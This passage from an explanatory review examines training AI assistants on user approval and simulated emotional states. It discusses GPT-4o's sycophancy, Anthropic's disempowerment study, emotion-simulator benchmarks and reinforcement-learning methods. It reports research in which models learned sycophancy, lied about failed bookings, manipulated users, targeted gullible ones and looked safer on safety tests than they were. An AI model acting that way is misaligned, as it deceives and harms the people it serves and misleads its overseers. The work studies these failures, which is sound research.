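The thumbs signal was one of several changes in the update, which also altered how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. It did not report a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

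The episode is stronger evidence about testing. The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they missed many of the same problems that the reward missed. If users like being told that they are right, a model that tells them so more often will do well both in training and in the test meant to catch its faults.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That could help when users come to regret a reply, but not when the reply has permanently changed their minds. OpenAI also promised measures that don't depend on users noticing the problem. It would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

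### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

OpenAI's account concerns one update, while Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar conflict between approval and users' interests across 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They defined a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values or what they did next, the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would push someone toward any of these states.

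A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. For example, regularly asking Claude whether one is a good person counts as moderate potential for distorted value judgments. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one step of a human's. The screening wrongly removed just over 10% of the conversations that should have been rated, so the rates may be slightly too low.

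Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. In the relationship cases, Claude often confidently judged people it knew only from the user's account, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote messages for users to send word for word.

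The researchers studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions, and was consistent across topics.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In the December sample, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives or former partners. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy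 theories and other distortions. Some had ended relationships or lost money, and most still held the beliefs.

Conversations with signs of regrettable actions had a much lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those with signs of distorted beliefs had a higher share. This fits the difference between poor foresight and altered judgment. People who sent a message and saw it go badly had a reason to lower their rating, but people who had adopted a false belief did not.

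The evidence is observational. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and we don't know how the same people would have rated a different reply. Users who click a thumbs button may differ from those who don't. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they missed any regret that a user expressed elsewhere or never mentioned to Claude. They also acknowledge that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to the system. The thumbs data therefore show that approval and disempowerment potential are correlated, but not that users approved because of the disempowerment potential.

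A further experiment tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the reply that the preference model scored highest. Selecting from more candidates did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies. The thumbs data had given reason to fear an increase, but a reward that leaves the rate unchanged won't solve the problem. The result is approximate because the grading model sometimes rated apparently equivalent replies differently.

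### Training on feedback from simulated users

Neither Anthropic's data nor OpenAI's account isolates the effect of training on user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated it with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and had the simulated users rate its replies. They repeatedly collected highly and poorly rated conversations and trained the model towards the highly rated ones and away from the poorly rated ones.

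They used four settings, each with a different flaw in the feedback:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the system highly if it encouraged them. The model learned to do so.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed but users couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
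- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience at first and gave later replies better ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, users rewarded agreement, and the model came to agree with even extreme views.

In the advice setting, conversations lasted two turns, so the model was rewarded for its effect on the user's later state. It learned to push users into a state in which they gave better ratings. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They expect better methods would make manipulation more effective.

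In another experiment, only some users of a therapy chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't explicitly call them gullible. Targeting these users raises the average reward, because they give higher ratings and the other users' ratings don't fall.

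The researchers' precautions were only partly effective. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on safety tests, which could make the model look safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the model from lying about bookings but led it to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training, and not at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

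The researchers built the flaws into the simulated users, so the experiments don't measure how many real people would reward such replies. They show that a model can learn to find these people during training if they exist. The harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but these too are small by current standards.

Tests with real users have since found milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and earning heart reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand received a heart. With a small weight on the heart reward, hearts rose by 9.7% and the average helpfulness score fell by 4%. With three times the weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. Hearts rose most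 in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Part of what the model learned was to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes kept saying goodbye to users who had not finished. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Many of the lost questions were probably generic ones like "How can I help you further?", which matter little, but reply B is also a question, and the training may discourage replies like it too.

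Clarifying questions also did poorly in Nie and colleagues' data. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to an early question but did give one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. This is a minor example of a reply getting no credit for a benefit that appears later. The team chose not to train directly on such signals and used them only to help rank candidate replies. Neither Meta team compared susceptible users with others, so their results don't show whether the targeting that Williams and colleagues simulated also happens with real people.

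### Where immediate preference works

Immediate preference is still a sound default for most of what people ask an assistant to do. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can see at once whether it works. The reply doesn't change what counts as a correct total, and its value hardly depends on how the user feels next week. None of the three faults does much damage here, and Anthropic's low rate for software conversations is consistent with this. Immediate ratings are also plentiful and easy to collect, whereas a follow-up a week later reaches fewer people and is also affected by everything else that happened to them in the meantime.

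However, the defence depends on what the rater can check, not on whether the topic is emotional. Booking a flight is a practical task, yet users in the simulation rewarded lies because they couldn't see that the booking had failed. A grieving user, on the other hand, can tell immediately when a reply is cold or confuses their mother with their sister, and a rating that reflects this is useful.

The defence of immediate preference is weakest when developers apply it to an average over all conversations. Suppose an update makes 2% of conversations 20 points worse and the other 98% one point better. The average still rises by more than half a point. In relationship advice, the ratings may not show the 20-point loss, because users may approve of the replies that harm them. A developer can keep immediate preference as the default and still test these conversations separately, with measures other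 than the user's approval.

Negative ratings may also be more reliable than positive ones. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and in Anthropic's data, ratings fell when users had come to regret what they did. A thumbs-up for reply A shows only that the user liked being reassured.

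## Modelling the user's emotional state

The *user state* is what the user feels, believes and needs at a given moment in a conversation. A developer who wants to reward a reply for how it changes the user first has to describe this state at each point, because a rating of the reply doesn't record how the user felt beforehand, what the reply changed or what the user needs next.

### A hidden state that replies change

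The system can only infer the user's emotional state from messages, which partly reveal it. A user who writes "I'm fine" might be fine, be embarrassed or have given up on the conversation.

Let *s*ₜ be the state before the system replies, *a*ₜ the reply, and *o*ₜ anything that happens outside the conversation, such as the partner finally texting back. Each turn then has two steps:

new state: *s*ₜ₊₁ ~ P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

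next message: *m*ₜ₊₁ ~ P(*m*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ₊₁, conversation so far)

The sign ~ means "drawn from". The new state is uncertain even when the old state and the reply are known, because no description of a person is complete.

A system that can't observe a user's emotional state can still estimate how probable different states are. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*, keep a short list of plain-language hypotheses about what the user needs. After each message, a language model calculates how probable the user's words would be under each hypothesis. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −2.0 if the user wants reassurance and −3.1 if they want help deciding whether to stay. The first need then fits about three times better (e^1.1), so it gets a probability of 75% and the second gets 25%. Unlike a full Bayesian update,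 this method doesn't multiply by the previous probabilities or give long messages more weight than short ones, although the model does see the earlier conversation when it scores the message.

A reply can also help reveal the user's state. The same system predicts how users with different needs would react to each candidate reply, and it favours replies that would draw different reactions. Either kind of user may respond to reassurance about the partner with "thanks". A question about what the user wants from the relationship is more likely to distinguish the two, so reply B from the earlier example has some value as a way to identify the user's needs, even before it helps them.

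Most simulations leave out the outside events *o*ₜ. Tan and colleagues include them, with 328 emotional situations and 1,152 events that make matters worse. For example, a user who regrets past choices might hear about more successful peers at a family gathering. The simulated user learns of the event but the system doesn't, so the system has to infer from the user's next message that something has happened. For simplicity, the researchers assume that the next emotional state depends only on the current one. If that state includes only the current emotion, the model can't capture that a fifth identical reassurance works less well than the first.

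### Recognising, forecasting and simulating

Recognising an emotion means inferring the user's present state from their messages. Forecasting means predicting the state that would follow a reply before it is sent. Simulating a person requires both forecasting their state and writing messages that someone in that state would plausibly write, while keeping both consistent throughout a conversation. A model may recognise emotions well but be bad at forecasting them or simulating a person.

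*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these steps on excerpts from human conversations about counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In the first task, a model read an excerpt and chose the best description of a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge or trust. In the second, it was given only those six descriptions and picked which of four continuations fitted them. Most of the 14 models got at least 80% right on the first task. On the second, most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%. Giving Gemini's reasoning to weaker models raised their scores by up to 76 percentage points.

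The second task is harder than what an assistant normally faces because the researchers withheld the conversation. Scores rose steadily as they restored more of it. People also found the task difficult. The human checkers agreed only moderately, and the researchers discarded nearly half the questions. An expert answered every question correctly, but in a sample of only 20 of those that remained. The result is still a reason for caution about simulated users, which have to turn a described state into believable behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can predict how a particular reply will affect someone's feelings, which neither task measured.

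### A single emotion score

Researchers describe the user's state in several ways, and a difficult case helps to compare them. Suppose the system asks the user with the evasive partner what they have noticed, and the user correctly realises that the partner has changed the subject every time the future came up. The user is now sadder but trusts the system more, and intends to raise the matter with the partner.

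The simplest description is one number. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, introduced SAGE, a test in which a language model plays someone seeking support and keeps an emotion score from 0 to 100. Before the conversation, a language model writes a personality, a detailed background story and rules for which kinds of reply will raise or lower the score. Each character also has a hidden intention, which it may hint at but not reveal. One turn then goes as follows:

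1. The assistant under test sends a reply.
2. A first prompt asks the simulator what the reply was meant to express, whether it fits the character's goal and hidden intention, what the character is thinking and how the character feels about the reply.
3. The simulator gives a change between −10 and +10, which a program adds to the score.
4. The program converts the score into a band: negative from 10, neutral from 40 and positive from 70. At 100 the character says thank you and goodbye, and below 10 it leaves.
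5. A second prompt supplies the band and the earlier analysis, and the simulator plans and writes the character's next message.

The assistant's result is the score after the last turn. In one published example, a character who goes to many events but feels that something is missing starts at 40. GPT-4o sympathised and asked which piece was missing, and the score rose to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to gaps in its own data, and the score fell to 30. OpenAI's o3 listed possible causes and some exercises, and the score rose to 45. But the character disclosed more after the two lower-scoring replies, mentioning an empty house to come home to after Gemini's and a painful rejection on a blind date after o3's. This is only one example, but the score doesn't directly measure what a conversation reveals.

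The word "emotion" is also misleading here. The simulator's instructions define it as how much the character enjoys and is engaged in the conversation, which is closer to satisfaction than to mood. The effect of a painful insight on the score would therefore depend on the character's hidden intention. Thirteen of the 100 characters want guidance towards self-reflection, so such an insight could raise their scores. Another 11 believe they did nothing wrong and want to hear agreement, so it would probably lower theirs. A single number can show whether the user valued the conversation, but not whether they are also sad.

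Tan and colleagues keep one emotional scale but track the user's level throughout the conversation. Their first measure is the average level. A user who goes from 20 to 40 to 60 has the same average as one who goes from 60 to 40 to 20, so a second measure compares how often the user moves up and down between each pair of levels, with more weight on large moves and moves out of the lowest states. A third gives the average level before and after a turn. These measures can show a dip followed by a recovery, which a final score would not show, but only if the recovery comes before the conversation ends.

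### Emotion and relationship in EIBench

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the user's negative emotion and relationship with the system, each from 0 to 100. Relationship means willingness to trust the system and keep engaging with it. Using two scores separates how upset users are from how they feel about the system. The benchmark has 2,222 scenarios of four types, 2,009 for training and 213 for testing. The researchers tested 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

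| Scene type | Example | Lowest and highest model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Support: comfort someone after an outside event | A user who has lost her job can't face telling her family | −43.3 to +56.5 |
| Charm: build rapport with a stranger | A new student meets a reserved roommate | +14.6 to +43.8 |
| Repair: rebuild trust after the model's own mistake | The model plays a partner who forgot an anniversary | −35.9 to +19.3 |
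| Defense: keep a boundary under pressure | A customer demands a refund after the deadline | −21.4 to −2.4 |

The same absolute level can mean different things in different scenarios, since an angry customer and a shy roommate start from different levels. Each scenario therefore has three anchors for each number: the starting value scores 0, a realistic good result scores +1 and a clear failure scores −1. The score changes linearly between these anchors and is capped at −1 and +1.

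Suppose negative emotion starts at 75 with a target of 30. If it ends at 45, it has moved 30 of the 45 points towards the target, for a score of 0.67. If relationship starts at 20 with a target of 50 and ends at 35, it has moved 15 of the 30 points, for a score of 0.5. With equal weights, the total is 0.58, or +58 on the scale in the table.

In the awkward case, the starting points are the same and the failure anchor for negative emotion is 95. The painful insight raises negative emotion from 75 to 85, halfway to failure, which scores −0.5. The relationship score again rises to 35, which scores +0.5. The two numbers describe this user better than one number could, but their total is 0, the same as if nothing had happened. Trust and attachment both raise the relationship score, so a user who is becoming dependent on the system can look like a success.

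Most models did well at comforting people and building rapport, but all 15 scored below zero on Defense, meaning the simulated user ended these conversations worse off than at the start. In one case, the small model Qwen3-8B answered a refund request by repeating the 14-day rule almost word for word. The user's negative emotion reached 91, relationship fell to 8, and the score was −0.81. Zhu and colleagues found that other models wrote long, polite replies that never addressed the complaint.

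Some of this may be unavoidable when the model correctly refuses a request. The researchers allowed for that by setting modest targets, so a conversation can succeed even if the user is unhappy with the decision. However, the scoring formula doesn't include whether the model kept the boundary. A model that gave the customer an improper refund might calm them and score well unless the simulator's instructions prevented it.

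### Unmet needs

Another approach is to describe the user's unmet needs. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses three: to have someone understand the situation, to have someone share and accept the feeling, and to regain a sense of purpose and the ability to act. Before the conversation, a language model rates the size of each need from the character's profile. After each reply, or every few replies, it records progress and damage separately for each need, so one reply can earn both credit and a penalty.

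A reply gets more credit for meeting a larger need. Suppose a user's need for understanding has a size of 6, their need for emotional acceptance has a size of 8, and they have no need on the third scale. The overall distance is √(6² + 8²), or 10, so points for understanding have a weight of 0.6 and points for acceptance a weight of 0.8. A reply that offers a new way of seeing the problem gains 3 points for understanding, which adds 1.8 to its total. If its tone is also cold, it loses 2 points for acceptance, which subtracts 1.6 and leaves a total of 0.2.

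This handles the awkward case better because the user's sadness doesn't lower the score by itself. The penalties apply to faults in the reply, such as coldness, lecturing or blame. A conversation can count as a success while the user's needs remain large, if the system has worked steadily in the right direction. But insights are scored on whether they are new and change the user's view of the problem, not on whether they are true, so a striking but false explanation of the partner's behaviour could earn the same 3 points as a true one.

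Tracking the user's needs separately also reveals a fault that a single final score can hide. In EMPA's 30 test scenarios, models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 often reached good final results but spent many turns validating feelings before moving on to understanding or action. A user who repeatedly gets reply A may be in a conversation like that.

### Beliefs and intentions

The awkward case is mainly about a change in what the user believes and plans to do, which the descriptions so far don't directly include. DialToM's six-part profile does include beliefs and plans, but only at a single moment. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator called Cog-Sim that updates the user's beliefs, desires and intentions during a conversation. It also names the user's emotion and tracks how pleasant and intense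 it is. Cog-Sim could represent the user in the awkward case as believing that the partner is avoiding commitment, wanting clarity, intending to ask for it and feeling sad.

Cog-Sim first classifies each reply as an attempt to influence the user, a request for information the user already has, or a purely social reply. Only an attempt to influence can change the user's beliefs, desires and intentions. The simulator proposes such a change, and fixed rules then limit it according to how the user tends to process arguments. All three kinds of reply can change the user's emotion.

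The rule makes it harder to change the simulated user's beliefs by accident, but it fits reply B poorly. "What have you noticed changing?" is a request for information the user already has. If Cog-Sim classifies it as one, the user's beliefs stay the same, even though people often realise something while answering a question. The simulated user in the awkward case could then reach the insight only if the system stated it.

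A record of the user's beliefs doesn't show whether they are true. A developer could write the real intentions of the user's partner into a simulated scenario and compare the user's beliefs with them at the end. This is much harder with real users, because usually neither the user nor the system knows what the partner intends.

### Whether simulated users behave like people

A detailed emotional state is useful only if it changes roughly as a person's would. Researchers have checked this in several ways, which give quite different kinds of evidence.

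SAGE had four annotators look at 100 points in conversations, with the same information as the simulator, and judge whether the character's score should go up or down. The simulator agreed with an individual annotator 85.3% of the time on average, and the annotators agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulator follows the script as a reader would. But guessing would give about 50% agreement, and the annotators judged only the direction of the change, not its size. They were also judging a fictional character whose hidden intention they had been told.

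Zhang and colleagues also report that SAGE scores correlate at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship. The language model DeepSeek-V3, not a person, filled in the questionnaire after reading the character's inner thoughts, which it had also written. SAGE scores correlate at 0.79 with ratings of empathy, which also came from DeepSeek-V3. These figures show that the model's judgments are consistent with each other, but not that they agree with people's.

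SAGE used four models in turn to play the user, and the resulting rankings of assistants correlated at 0.84 to 0.94. The scores themselves varied considerably, averaging 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 as the user and 64.8 with GPT-4o, which gave more credit for superficial reassurance. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which simulator produced it.

EIBench gave similar results. Rankings from two user simulators, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a correlation of 0.93 after the researchers excluded those two models from the rankings. Each had ranked higher when it also simulated the user. Qwen3-Max ranked third with itself as the user and eleventh with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself and tenth with Qwen3-Max. Like human raters, different simulators can also make the same mistakes, and models trained on much the same text probably share some of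 them.

Zhu and colleagues ran 4,416 comparisons in which an annotator played the user from a written profile, talked to two unnamed models side by side and chose the better one. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's ranking and at 0.70 with DeepSeek's.

The correlation of 0.82 depends heavily on the weakest models. Excluding Qwen3-Max itself, the simulator and the annotators ranked the same five models last. Among the other nine, the correlation between the published ranks is only about 0.35. The simulator ranked Gemini 3 Flash eighth and Kimi K2.6 fifth, while the annotators ranked them second and tenth. After reading some of the conversations, the researchers suggested that people liked how Gemini placed itself on the user's side, with phrases such as "let's figure this out together". The simulator may be good enough to tell a weak model from a strong one but not to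 choose between two strong ones, which developers more often need to do.

EMPA's main tests check whether its score follows its own rules. In 251 cases, the researchers kept a reply but reversed some of the character's priorities, and the score fell in 72.5% of them. In another 98, they replaced a good reply with platitudes, slogans or psychological jargon, and the score fell in 81.6%. They call these replacements sycophantic, though the fault is empty sympathy rather than unjustified agreement. The scoring instructions require penalties for such replies, so a fall was to be expected. The result is still useful because a simpler score the researchers tried rose on average for the same replacements.

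Simulated users are known to behave in ways that real people may not. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models tend to play users who are too cooperative, and Ma and colleagues cite reports of simulated users who accept too much or never stop refusing. To correct this, the EIBench simulator has instructions not to accept an apology too quickly, and half of EMPA's test characters are defensive. These changes make simulated users more difficult, but not necessarily more realistic. Designers who set by hand how stubborn a grieving user is after a clumsy reply are guessing how real people would react.

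The annotators in the SAGE and EIBench studies were judging or acting out someone else's problem. For a direct test, researchers would ask people with problems of their own to report how they feel after each reply, then give the simulator the same conversation and compare its forecasts with those reports. They should also report results separately for the people most at risk. The simulator's accuracy matters more once developers train a model on its scores, because training pushes the model towards replies that the simulator overrates.

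### What "verifiable" means

Wang and colleagues divide SAGE's final score by 100 and use the result as a reward, which they call a verifiable emotion reward. The term "verifiable" comes from training on mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one or run the code to see whether it works. In those cases, the reward depends on something outside the model that produced the answer.

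SAGE's emotion scores can't be checked against a correct answer. According to Wang and colleagues, each score comes from a fixed, visible procedure, so another researcher using the same character, conversation and simulator should get the same number and can read the reasoning that led to it. This is an advantage over a reward model that outputs only a number, but a reproducible score can still be wrong. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could each give a reply the same score every time and still disagree about how it made the same character feel. Only a person's own report, or a later measure of how they are doing, could help show which score was more accurate.

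### After the last message

All these states stop changing when the conversation ends. A SAGE character says goodbye when its emotion score reaches 100, and an EIBench conversation in the main experiments ends after at most eight turns. The researchers then score the final state or how the state changed during the conversation.

The simulators model the effects of replies, but not how the user's state keeps changing during the following week. At most of that week's update steps, as defined at the start of this section, there is no reply *a*ₜ, only outside events and what the user does about them. Even Tan and colleagues' disturbances happen between one message and the next. A developer could use a language model to write the rest of the week, but the generated account would have to specify whether the partner wants a relationship and how the frank talk goes, and those details would largely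 determine whether reply A or reply B led to the better outcome.

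## Rewarding a whole conversation

Simulators such as SAGE track how a user feels after each reply, so a developer can reward a system for the effect of a whole conversation as well as for each reply. The developer can then reward a question that has little immediate effect but helps bring relief three turns later. It is hard, however, to work out which replies helped.

### The return

The *return* at turn *t* is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the last one:

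*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Only the current reply's reward counts if γ is 0, while all rewards count equally if γ is 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward nine turns later counts for 63% of its value and one 29 turns later for 23%. Discounting makes learning steadier because a distant reward also depends on everything that happens in between. However, it also gives early relief more weight than equal relief later.

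*Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (2023) already maximised a return, which is a discounted sum of rewards over several turns. More recent methods take their rewards from a language model that plays or judges the user.

### Credit assignment

*Credit assignment* is working out which replies caused a result that appears only later. If a simulated user finishes a ten-turn conversation with a score of 80 out of 100, and that score is the only reward, all ten replies have the same undiscounted return. The score doesn't show whether the fourth reply did all the good, or whether the sixth was hurtful and the last four repaired the damage.

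Averaging over many conversations can show which replies help, because helpful replies appear more often in conversations that end well, but it is slow. In the simplest case, ten replies each add an independent and equally variable amount to the final score. For any one reply, nine-tenths of the variation in the score then comes from the other nine, so measuring its effect takes about ten times as many conversations as it would if its contribution could be observed separately.

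### Policy gradients and GRPO

Most of these methods use a *policy gradient*, which works like this:

1. The model holds complete conversations with a simulated user, drawing each reply at random from its own probabilities.
2. The simulator or a separate judge supplies the rewards, and a program adds them up into returns.
3. For each reply, training calculates the small change to the model that would make that reply more probable, and multiplies it by a weight based on the return.
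4. The developer applies the sum of these changes and starts again with the updated model.

Likelihood training makes the same kind of change but gives every reply in the dataset a weight of 1. In a policy gradient the weight is usually an *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. A negative advantage makes a reply less probable. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm, trains a second network called a critic to predict the return. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, needs no critic because it compares several attempts at the same scenario.

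For example, four conversations might end with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.255. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about +1.2, +0.4, 0 and −1.6. Every reply is weighted by its conversation's advantage, so even clumsy replies in the best conversation get a positive weight. If all four conversations had ended with the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from that scenario.

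### RLVER: one reward at the end

Wang and colleagues used SAGE's final emotion score as the only measure of a conversation's success. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on 500 scenarios that covered eight kinds of user goal and lasted at most ten turns each. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. The researchers tried PPO and GRPO, each with and without an instruction to reason before replying.

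They tested the results on the Sentient Benchmark, SAGE's set of emotional support scenarios, and on a similar test of everyday chat. A support conversation counts as a success if the score reaches 100 and a failure if it ends below 10.

| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Success | Failure | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
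| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 32% | 14% | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

A single reward at the end of a conversation can evidently teach a small model a great deal about pleasing this simulated user. The best version's scores in maths, coding and following instructions changed by less than two points. The improvement carried over only partly to everyday chat. The best trained model beat o3 by 16.5 points on support, which it had trained on, but trailed it by 20.9 points on chat. It still failed in 30% of its chat conversations.

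Models that did not reason before replying drifted towards stock lines such as "You're not alone". The reasoning step probably helped, but it was not the only difference between the prompts. The prompt without reasoning also told the model that friendly replies are usually brief, casual and made of everyday words, which encourages stock phrases.

After training, the model also gave more praise and showed more of what the researchers call deep empathy, which rose more than eightfold in the best version. It rarely gave advice before or after training. Wang and colleagues see this as a shift from shallow solutions to real empathy. But their category of deep empathy includes agreeing with the user's view, and a simulated user who enjoys agreement and praise would have produced the same shift. For someone who keeps asking whether a partner is losing interest, such a model may respond more like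 reply A, the reassurance, than reply B, the question.

Making the simulated user harder to please did not help. Wang and colleagues built a more reserved version that accepted 33% of the model's strategies instead of 52%. The reasoning model trained with this user scored 66.4 on the ordinary benchmark, and the non-reasoning model scored 19.8. When tested with the harder user, both also did worse than models trained with the easier one. The researchers suggest that a user who rarely responds well gives a weak model too little to learn from.

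### MICA: rewarding progress at each turn

Feedback after every reply is one way to ease the credit problem. In MICA, Zhang and colleagues start from the overall distance in EMPA, which combines the user's three unmet needs into one number. Each reply's reward is the amount by which it shortens this distance. If the distance is 10 at the start and 9, 9 and 6 after three replies, the rewards are:

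| Reply | Distance before | Distance after | Reward | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The rewards add up to 4, the total fall from 10 to 6. Reply 2 has a reward of 0 but a return of 3, because its return includes the reward for reply 3. Reply 2 may have been a question that made reply 3 possible, or it may have been a wasted turn. With a discount of 0.95, the value Zhang and colleagues used, the three returns are 3.71, 2.85 and 3.

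Rewarding the distance itself would be simpler, but the reward would mostly reflect the earlier conversation, so a poor reply to a user who already feels better would score higher than a good reply to someone in despair. In the researchers' tests, rewarding the change worked better on all three benchmarks.

MICA then calculates two advantages for each reply. One compares the reply's return with the returns at the same turn in the group of conversations from the same scenario, because returns vary with the turn number. The other compares the reply's immediate reward with the immediate rewards at all turns in the group, because these vary little from turn to turn. In both cases, MICA subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. It then combines the two advantages with equal weight.

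To see what the mixture does, take a second conversation in which the distance goes from 10 to 8 and stays there. Its rewards are 2, 0 and 0.

| Reply | Immediate reward | Return | Advantage from return | Advantage from reward | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1, reply 1 | 1 | 4 | +1 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Conversation 1, reply 2 | 0 | 3 | +1 | −0.87 | +0.07 |
| Conversation 1, reply 3 | 3 | 3 | +1 | +1.73 | +1.37 |
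| Conversation 2, reply 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| Conversation 2, reply 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.93 |
| Conversation 2, reply 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.93 |

The opening reply in conversation 2 brought more immediate relief, but training makes it slightly less probable because the conversation then stalled. Under GRPO, all three replies in conversation 1 would have received the same credit. The comparison between the conversations is only approximate, because by turn 2 the two users have heard different things and the model responds to a different situation in each.

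Zhang and colleagues trained four Qwen models on 727 scenarios, with four conversations per group and at most 15 turns for the two smaller models or 30 for the larger ones. GRPO received the same rewards, added up over each conversation. A further method, a version of an algorithm called REINFORCE++, credited each reply only with its own immediate reward. These are the scores on EMPA:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Immediate rewards only | MICA |
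|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

MICA beat GRPO at every model size, by 30 points on the 7B model and by 8 to 12 on the others. Immediate rewards alone account for 41% to 74% of that lead, so much of the benefit comes from scoring the user's reaction to each reply, and the rest from accounting for later effects. Gains on two tests of emotional reasoning that involve no simulated user were small, between 1.3 and 4.2 points.

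### When progress rewards leave the goal unchanged

Rewarding progress can go wrong. Suppose a developer rewards every improvement in mood but never charges for a setback. A model could then upset the user and soothe them again, over and over, and collect a reward each time. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. If Φ is any number that depends only on the state, called a *potential*, a developer can add

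γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

to an existing reward without changing which policies are best. They also proved that no other reward for moving between states is safe in general.

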